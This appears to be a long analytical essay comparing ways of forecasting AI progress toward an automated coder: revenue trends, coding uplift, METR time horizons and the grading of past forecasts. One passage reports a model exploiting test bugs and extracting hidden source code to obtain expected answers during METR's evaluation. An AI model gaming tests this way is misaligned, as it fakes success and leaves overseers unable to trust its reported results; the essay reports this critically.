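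The growth rate is also hard to choose. Anthropic's tenfold growth is a poor guide to how fast the leading company's revenue grows, because Anthropic started far behind and won business from the leader. The leading company's revenue grew fivefold in about a year, from OpenAI's $13 billion in August 2025 to Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July 2026. That is at the bottom of the range used in the forecast, and part of the increase came from Anthropic counting sales through cloud platforms in full.

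Growth since August has been slower still. Anthropic's run rate rose by about a quarter in the three months to the end of October, or 2.4-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $650 billion in March 2029. Growth was much faster in October alone, and if every month matched it, revenue would grow nearly fivefold a year and reach $650 billion in February 2028. The forecast therefore shifts by more than a year depending on whether it uses one month of data or three.

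Anthropic's own reported expectations are lower. *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the company told investors to expect $200 billion of revenue in 2028. If that total roughly equals the run rate in the middle of 2028, it implies growth of only about 1.8-fold a year from July 2026, and revenue would reach the $650 billion threshold around July 2030. A company that is about to sell shares has reasons to give an impressive forecast, but also to promise only what it can deliver. Even so, 1.8 is so far below the range of five to seven that a forecaster who uses that range needs to explain why the company has badly underestimated its own sales.

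### Does revenue track capability closely enough?

Lifland and his co-authors acknowledge that margins and the allocation of computing power also affect revenue, and Anthropic's accounts suggest the effect has been large. The company's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose roughly fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. On the historical curve, a fivefold increase in revenue corresponds to about 11 ECI points. Some of the increase may reflect better models, for which customers will pay more. The rest came from prices, efficiency and how computing power was split between training and serving customers, but a curve that relates revenue only to capability attributes the whole increase to better models.

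Such gains can't continue indefinitely. If each dollar of computing brings in a stable amount of revenue from now on, revenue can grow only as fast as spending on computing. The same gain in ECI would then bring a smaller rise in revenue than in the past. The forecast uses a growth rate below the historical one to try to account for this, but how far below is a matter of judgment.

They also warn that revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI, even with margins and computing shares held constant. One reason is that the spacing of the index depends on how its designers set it up. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares ECI to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 is not the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. "Tenfold per 15 points" could therefore partly reflect how the index was built. This has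 little effect on the forecast date as long as ECI keeps rising steadily, because any distortion in the spacing affects both the revenue curve and the capability trend, but it matters more when capability suddenly jumps.

Such a jump may have happened in the autumn. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record ECI of 174, 13 points above the starting value in the August model. On the historical curve, a 13-point gain corresponds to a 7.4-fold increase in revenue, which would take $65 billion to about $480 billion. Anthropic's run rate on October 31 was $81 billion.

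The comparison is harsh, because a model that new can hardly have affected October's sales, and 161 may have been a point on a trend line rather than the score of the best model in August. But it exposes a gap in the formula, which includes no delay between a better model and the purchases that follow, although companies need time to test a product, agree on a budget and train their staff. If revenue climbs steeply over the next year without much further progress in ECI, the curve was right and sales lagged behind it. If it doesn't, each ECI point now brings in less revenue than before.

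One reader of the August post argued that competition could hold revenue down however capable the models became, if several companies offered equally good ones. Another argued that revenue from trial projects and from customers partly financed by their AI suppliers could keep rising while capability stood still. The first problem would make a revenue-based forecast too late and the second would make it too early, so shifting the date in one direction can't fix both. When the group sharply shortened its forecasts in November, none of the simple extrapolations in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used revenue.

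### The coding-uplift method

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to engineers' speed, and an uplift of 2 means that they work twice as fast. The simple version of this method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

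months = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21

Twenty-one months from August 2026 is May 2028. The full model, in which AI speeds up its own development, gives an earlier median of October 2027 when Kokotajlo uses uplift alone. Its inferred uplift for the Automated Coder is also higher, at 32 in the median case. Using that value in the simple version delays the date by only three or four months.

Uplift gets the most weight because its value at the Automated Coder is easier to estimate than the corresponding revenue or time horizon, and because the authors think it grows more like a plain exponential than time horizon does. It also concerns what they want to forecast, which is how much coding work AI does inside AI companies, while revenue includes recipes, customer service and every other paid use.

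The method's weakness is that nobody knows today's uplift. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but considers this result biased downward because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. If everything else stayed the same, replacing Kokotajlo's figure of 2 with 4 would bring the forecast for the Automated Coder forward to September 2027, while replacing it with 1.2 would delay it to May 2029.

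The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months. The extra speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. This estimate is raised to about 3.5 months because the later survey was about an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo then settles on five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think that progress is slower. The two uplift figures aren't fully comparable, since the earlier one is a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey.

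Better studies would help, but agents have made uplift harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no longer shows how much a developer gets done. Estimates of time saved can also be too high because, as Epoch AI points out, people use AI to write some code that wouldn't have been worth writing by hand. If an agent spends ten minutes on a chart that would have taken an engineer a day, the engineer hasn't gained a day's worth of value, because nobody would have made the chart without AI.

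Anthropic's current revenue is known fairly well, but its revenue at the Automated Coder could be $200 billion or several trillion. Uplift at the Automated Coder is easier to estimate, but today's uplift could be 1.2 or 4. At Kokotajlo's doubling time, each of these ranges leaves the date uncertain by well over a year, so the authors prefer uplift more for its relevance to coding than for its precision.

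A reader of the post questioned whether uplift measures the right thing. Suppose a job used to take an engineer an hour, and AI now does everything instantly except three minutes of decisions that only a person can make. Uplift is 20, but the company still needs its engineers because the AI couldn't finish any job alone. Someone replied that AI has been continuously taking over more of the work, so uplift is a reasonable sign of how close it is to doing everything. That is plausible if the remaining human tasks disappear at about the same rate as the earlier ones. But if the last few tasks are unusually hard, uplift could stay at 20 for years without an Automated Coder. Data on how often agents finish a project without an engineer's help would address the objection more directly than another survey about speed.

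### How independent are the three methods?

The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo was struck that they did so independently. The agreement affected the published forecast by making him slightly more confident. The authors say they chose the numbers without looking at the results, except that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing its settings. They concede that they may still have unconsciously favored numbers that would confirm their existing views.

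The two methods could easily agree. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, it grows about 5.3-fold in a year, almost the same as the assumed sixfold growth in revenue. Whether the methods give the same date for the Automated Coder therefore depends mostly on the revenue threshold. Starting from $65 billion, revenue would reach about $1.5 trillion in May 2028, the same month that the simple uplift model gives, but it would reach $200 billion in the spring of 2027. Forecasters who already expect the Automated Coder in about two years are likely to find a threshold near $1.5 trillion more natural than one near $200 billion, even if they never calculate the date.

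The three methods also rely on the same model of computing power and research progress. Each method sets the level of capability that an Automated Coder needs, and the model then determines when AI reaches that level. A sharp fall in data center investment next year would therefore delay all three dates.

The three measures also share a real-world cause. A strong new model does longer tasks, makes engineers faster and attracts customers, so all three should rise together even if none of them predicts full automation. Much of the evidence also comes from one company, since both the uplift surveys and the recent revenue figures are Anthropic's. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raises a similar doubt about benchmarks. Growth in both ECI and time horizon appeared to speed up in 2024, but the two may share a measurement problem, in which case one doesn't confirm the other.

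The agreement still has some value, because the methods are prone to different measurement errors. Anthropic's employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, but that would not inflate the company's sales. A price war would reduce revenue without changing how AI performs on test tasks. If one measure had been badly wrong about the recent pace of progress, the dates would probably have differed more. The agreement can't rule out a mistake common to all three methods, such as assuming that the last part of coding work will be as easy to automate as the rest.

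The forecasts vary more between forecasters than between methods. Kokotajlo's median is November 2027 and Lifland's is January 2030, even though they use the same model and have discussed the same evidence for years. When a reader of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* on LessWrong noted that their forecasts had not converged, Lifland called this somewhat concerning. Because the forecasts depend so much on judgment, three similar dates from one forecaster are weaker support than similar dates from three people working separately.

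### Automated coding and human review

The method forecasts when an Automated Coder will exist, but a company that had one could still review all its code. The forecast also concerns the AI that one leading company uses internally, whereas the revenue comes from customers around the world, and neither ECI nor revenue shows who approved the work. Forecasting when agents will work unsupervised would also require an estimate of how quickly companies reduce review once a model no longer needs much help, which the revenue method doesn't include.

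## What does the length of tasks that AI can complete predict?

According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs. A two-hour horizon means the AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so the agent might finish in 20 minutes. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can safely work alone. How long agents run before somebody steps in depends on their users as well as on the model.

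### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

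An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and automatic checks record whether it passed. The tasks are self-contained, and neither the people nor the agents have the background knowledge that an employee would have. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

Finally, METR fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The logarithm makes the step from one hour to two count as much as the step from ten to twenty. The formula that METR (2026) uses can take this form:

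success rate = 1 / (1 + (task length / h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. If the 80% horizon was 1.1 hours, *β* was about 0.58, and it should succeed at roughly 90% of 15-minute tasks and 31% of 48-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR looked at how an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the agent's horizon at the time. The agent always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

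### The trend, and the shortage of long tasks

METR's original study tested 12 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, the longest of which took about eight hours. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that the time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about two hours for OpenAI's o3, doubling roughly every seven months.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the models' time horizons. It found that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days since 2024. The old set gave a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023, so the speed-up came partly from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

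| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the very wide interval for Opus 4.6 to the model having nearly exhausted the set of tasks. METR can find where an agent starts to fail only if some tasks are too hard for it. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that it rates at eight hours or more. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

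A month later, cheating made the measurement worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The cheating is more informative than the horizon for deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised, because somebody needs to check the work of an agent that fakes passing results.

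METR still publishes horizons for current models, now with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In September, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of rating conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). It updated its horizon chart on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

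Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR previously found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 15 or 100. If researchers overestimate all long tasks by the same factor, the horizon is too high but its doubling time is still right. If they overestimate more as tasks get longer, the measured growth is too fast as well.

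The pace of the trend has held up better than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

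Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so once models can do the shortest, they can soon do the longest. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably made progress look faster than it was.

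Growth has not slowed since then, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in early 2025, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later. The horizon therefore doubled every 3.3 months, and even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 implies that it doubled about every five months.

### From 12 hours to a work-year

Forecasters often ask when the horizon will reach a work-year, or about 2,000 hours. From 12 hours, that takes

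log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4 doublings

At 4.3 months per doubling, the total is about 32 months, which moves the date from February 2026 to October 2028. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 gives almost the same date, September 2028, because 5.6 more doublings take 24 months.

The work-year task here is a single project whose later steps depend on earlier ones, such as repairing a complex system where each fix exposes a new fault. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

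Requiring 80% success delays the date to January 2030. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was about 1.1 hours, so it must double 10.8 times, which takes 47 months. This assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, as they roughly have so far.

| Doubling time | Months to 2,000 hours at 50% success | Months at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (original trend) | 52 | 76 |
| 4.3 months (trend since 2023) | 32 | 47 |
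| 2.9 months (trend since 2024) | 21 | 31 |
| 4.3 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 23 | 29 |

The last row allows for a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and there is some evidence that it does. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. If the first doubling takes 4.3 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4.3 / 0.1 = 43 months, and the horizon would become infinite in September 2029. An AI would have an infinite horizon if it could do any task a person can, however long.

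Errors in the starting point matter less. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 was really 5.3 hours, AI would reach a horizon of one work-year in 37 months instead of 32. If it was 66 hours, AI would get there in 21 months. Uncertainty in the doubling time since 2023 has a similar effect, giving a range of 26 to 39 months.

The 80% figure is especially sensitive to failures on easy tasks. When METR changed every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so fitting it to occasional failures on easy tasks makes it slope more gently everywhere. This lowers the predicted success rate on one-hour tasks and raises it on very long ones.

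### Reliability and the cost of failure

An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful. Suppose a job takes an engineer 12 hours, and checking whether the agent has done it properly takes half an hour. If the engineer always tries the agent first and redoes the failures by hand, the average job takes 0.5 + 0.5 × 12 = 6.5 hours. A company would pay for that saving, but the saving depends on the half-hour check. A rising 50% horizon is therefore a reason to expect more sales, and much weaker evidence that anyone will stop reviewing the agent's work.

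How reliable an agent must be to work without the check depends on what its failures cost. If an unreviewed success saves $500 and a failure costs *C*, skipping review pays off only when

success rate > C / (500 + C)

If cleaning up after a failure also costs $500, the break-even reliability is 50%. It rises to 80% if cleanup costs $2,000, and to 99% if it costs $49,500, perhaps because the failure shuts down an online shop for an afternoon. When failures harm customers or the public, the company's own costs understate how reliable the AI should be.

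METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 16 seconds. The curve fits short tasks poorly, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower, but it would still be far below the 50% horizon of 12 hours. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend. At 4.3 months per doubling, the 99% horizon would take nearly three years to grow from 16 seconds to one hour, about as long as the 50% horizon would take to reach a work-year.

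Companies may not have to wait that long for every kind of work. GPT-5 was completely reliable on a third of the tasks near its horizon, so a company that could tell in advance which jobs belonged to that third might safely stop checking them. A horizon averages over the whole set of tasks and doesn't identify the reliable ones, so it could overstate or understate what an agent can do unsupervised in a particular job.

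### Passing tests and doing acceptable work

Automatic checks also pass work that people would reject. In the SWE-bench benchmark, an AI tries to fix reported problems in real open-source software, and each attempt passes or fails a set of tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, rejected half of the changes that had passed, citing code quality and broken conventions.

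Not all of the rejected changes were dangerous or even wrong. A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't match the rest of the project. An author who got those comments could often fix the code, but an agent working without review gets no comments. If maintainers rejected half of all passing work however long the task, Opus 4.6 would produce acceptable results on 25% of 12-hour tasks and on at most 50% of even the shortest tasks.

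METR acknowledges the problem. In its follow-up work, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests, and its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR gives this as one reason why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

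The November update included a few such tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the METR staff who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing evaluations, though. Faisal notes that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this, while every model a year ago was clearly below it. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

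Records of real work inside AI companies suggest that AI's time horizons are much shorter on that work than METR's chart implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data published by OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons for the tasks that employees actually give to AI. By Faisal's account, these horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam derived those longer estimates from the models' ECI scores, so they are not METR measurements.

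A small share of impossible jobs could explain much of that gap. Suppose 15% of the jobs that employees give an agent can't be done, perhaps because the request leaves out something essential. To succeed at 80% of all jobs, the agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. On the curve for Opus 4.6, this cuts the 80% horizon from 1.1 hours to six minutes. Critics have raised impossible tasks as an objection to Naam's comparison, which is fair if the comparison is meant to measure the models' capability. But the lower figure is a better guide to unsupervised use, because employees do give agents badly specified jobs and somebody has to notice when the result is useless.

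The gap may be smaller at 50% success. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the OpenAI report that Naam draws on, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided, up from 23% in March. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on real research, at a time when models could reportedly do week-long tasks in METR's set. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

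Naam argues that horizons on real work are also growing much more slowly than METR's, based on OpenAI's 80% figures from June to October. But unless employees began handing over easier tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% implies that the 50% horizon grew three- to sixfold in seven months, depending on how steeply success falls with task length. That is at least as fast as METR's trend since 2023. If the horizon on real work keeps pace with that trend but starts from three hours in October 2026, a work-year is 9.4 doublings away, and the 50% horizon would reach it in about February 2030 instead of October 2028.

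## Which signals have forecast AI progress best so far?

Since early 2025, most forecasters outside the AI companies have underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. Their record on benchmarks and time horizons is more mixed. Hardly anyone has published a forecast about unsupervised use that others could check afterwards.

### The grading of AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it makes numerical predictions with dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, scored its figures for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* using a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is matching the scenario's schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

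Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading AI company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. The rise took about six months instead of two or three, so OpenAI's valuation grew at roughly 0.4 times the scenario's pace.

The authors convert a multiplier into a date by dividing the scenario's timeline by it. In *AI 2027*, full coding automation arrives at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 0.65 times that pace, it would arrive after 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, in December 2027.

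At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the scenario. The scenario's forecast was much less accurate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that people have screened for errors. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%.

The 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model in which coding automation arrives on the scenario's schedule. But it was growing only 0.66 times as fast as the curve in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

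The overall pace in February was about 65%, but that figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo average within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

In the August grading, Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. If it continued at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The February and August figures aren't directly comparable, because since February they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping the SWE-bench miss raises the average, while dropping predictions that were mostly on schedule probably lowers it. The biggest miss in August was how much ordinary people worry about AI, which has grown far more slowly than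 in the scenario.

Revenue has since moved well ahead of the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. OpenAI, which counts its sales more conservatively, had also passed $40 billion by then. The scenario has the leader reaching $55 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic probably passed that level around the start of July, after 15 months instead of 21, or about 1.4 times the scenario's pace.

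Time horizon looks set to fall behind the scenario's schedule, which has the 80% horizon reaching about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Todd expects about six hours. The gap is 4.3 doublings, or about a year and a half at the rate METR has measured since 2023. The horizon was on schedule at the end of 2025 because the scenario's curve was still fairly flat. To stay on schedule, the horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks from February.

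AI's effect on the speed of AI research was also well behind schedule in both gradings, largely because the authors had lowered their estimate of where it started. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold, which would put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. Even their most aggressive model in August had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But the new figure is itself an estimate, whereas revenue forecasts can be compared with a company's accounts. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

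### How far off were other forecasters?

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict how AI would progress that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
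|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Run-rate revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Revenue forecasts clearly missed by the most in this table, but the comparison is unfair because percentage scores can't go above 100 and revenue has no such limit. A forecast of 60%, for example, can't be too low by a factor of two.

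The survey also gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue, $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that even with the right figure, people who expected revenue to double or triple would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, so these respondents expected far too little even though they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone else.

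We can compare the measures by how early or late each forecast came true. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with outcomes, which lets us do this for four predictions about the end of 2026. Superforecasters are people with very good records of predicting geopolitical events.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened | How early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | at least 5 months |
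| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 | 8 months |
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025 | at least 12 months |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 | at least 12 months |

By this standard, the revenue forecast missed by the least and the benchmark forecasts missed by the most. Todd had also forecast that FrontierMath scores would reach 97% in 2030, but they reached 94% in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both benchmarks, so a typical forecast would have been further off. The table doesn't prove that revenue is easier to predict, because different people made the forecasts, possibly at different times.

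A forecast's accuracy seems to depend at least as much on who made it as on what it was about. The AI Digest's respondents predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. Todd, writing in August 2025 with more information, predicted a lower score for a full year later. Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so many forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. Respondents who assumed the faster trend would continue did better.

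Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and they did so only slightly. Todd suggests that it would have been reasonable to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts fell between them and the company leaders.

Good benchmark forecasts didn't help people predict what higher scores would lead to. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because inventing a proof seemed much harder than answering difficult questions whose answers are known. Similarly, a forecaster could predict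 benchmark scores correctly and still be decades off on when, if ever, rising scores will lead people to stop supervising agents.

Revenue is the only measure Todd may have overestimated, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. The latest figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to about $131 billion, so if the forecast covers only those two, their revenue would have to grow by about 70% in two months to reach it.

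### FutureSearch's forecast and the critics of AI 2027

For the *AI 2027* scenario, FutureSearch showed how a company could earn $100 billion a year by mid-2027, but its own median forecast for OpenAI's run rate at that time was $39 billion. In *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025), FutureSearch gave an 80% chance that the figure would fall between $11 billion and $70 billion.

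OpenAI passed $40 billion by August 2026, about ten months earlier than forecast. FutureSearch had marked the forecast as out of date two months before that. OpenAI is still within the forecast's interval, but its run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, so growth of about 40% by mid-2027 would take it past the upper end.

FutureSearch was further off on where the money would come from. In its median forecast, agents bring in only $3.7 billion in mid-2027, mostly from research assistants that people oversee, and OpenAI sells no AI software engineers. Based on TickerTrends' estimate, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, probably had a higher run rate than that by itself in August 2026. FutureSearch thought OpenAI would reach $70 billion only if agents could replace workers in areas such as customer service and software engineering. The share of revenue from agents matters more for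 predicting autonomy than total revenue does, and FutureSearch's forecast was badly wrong about that share even though it was roughly right about the total.

Some early readers thought the revenue in *AI 2027* was far too high. *Comments on “AI 2027”*, a forum critique posted soon after the scenario came out, called its figure of $140 billion for 2027 implausible. OpenAI was projecting only $125 billion for 2029, and FutureSearch called even that highly implausible in Gradient Flow's *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*.

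The $140 billion now looks attainable. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026. If it keeps growing at the pace of the previous three months, which was slow for Anthropic, it will reach $140 billion around June 2027. The critique also predicted that AI companies would have trouble raising money, but Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale.

Some of the critique's reasons were better than its conclusion. It argued that OpenAI was unlikely to dominate sales of agents because it had no clear technical lead, and Anthropic has since taken much of that market. This doesn't count against the scenario's revenue forecast, which is for a fictional company that stands for whichever one is ahead. But the scenario also gives that company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, while Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate the real lead at zero to two months.

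The critique also argued that the scenario's revenue depended on agents working independently, and that AI companies might not be able to make agents trustworthy enough to do so. Revenue has grown even faster than in the scenario, although people still supervise many of the agents they pay for. The critique was therefore wrong to assume that sales on this scale would require independent agents. For the same reason, today's sales don't show that agents already work independently.

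### OpenAI's missed targets

OpenAI's revenue has fallen short of its plans more than once. In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had missed a revenue goal and that its user growth was slowing. Shares in SoftBank, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, fell 10% on the news (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*).

In October, the Financial Times reported on documents that OpenAI had shown to investors, and news sites disagreed about what they meant. *AI Bubble Teetering on the Brink* (Wilkins, 2026) says OpenAI had cut its 2026 revenue forecast by $20 billion. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) instead compares the run rate of nearly $50 billion with earlier press figures that were about $20 billion higher, and attributes the gap to different ways of counting.

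Only Wilkins's version describes a failed forecast. Blake's fits better with OpenAI's statements, since the company had put its run rate at just over $40 billion in August and never claimed $70 billion. But both could be true, because OpenAI could have lowered its plans for the year while the press overstated its current sales.

The latest reports make it more likely that OpenAI missed its revenue targets. Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) quotes a December 4 Guardian report that OpenAI was missing its internal targets and had struggled to increase sales since September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, attributes the slowdown to a weak reception for the company's newest models. A year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had hinted that revenue could reach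 $100 billion by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*). OpenAI would have to double its September run rate to reach that figure.

Managers often set internal sales targets that they expect to miss about half the time, to push their staff, so a target isn't quite a forecast. OpenAI could therefore miss its own targets while outsiders underestimate the whole industry's revenue.

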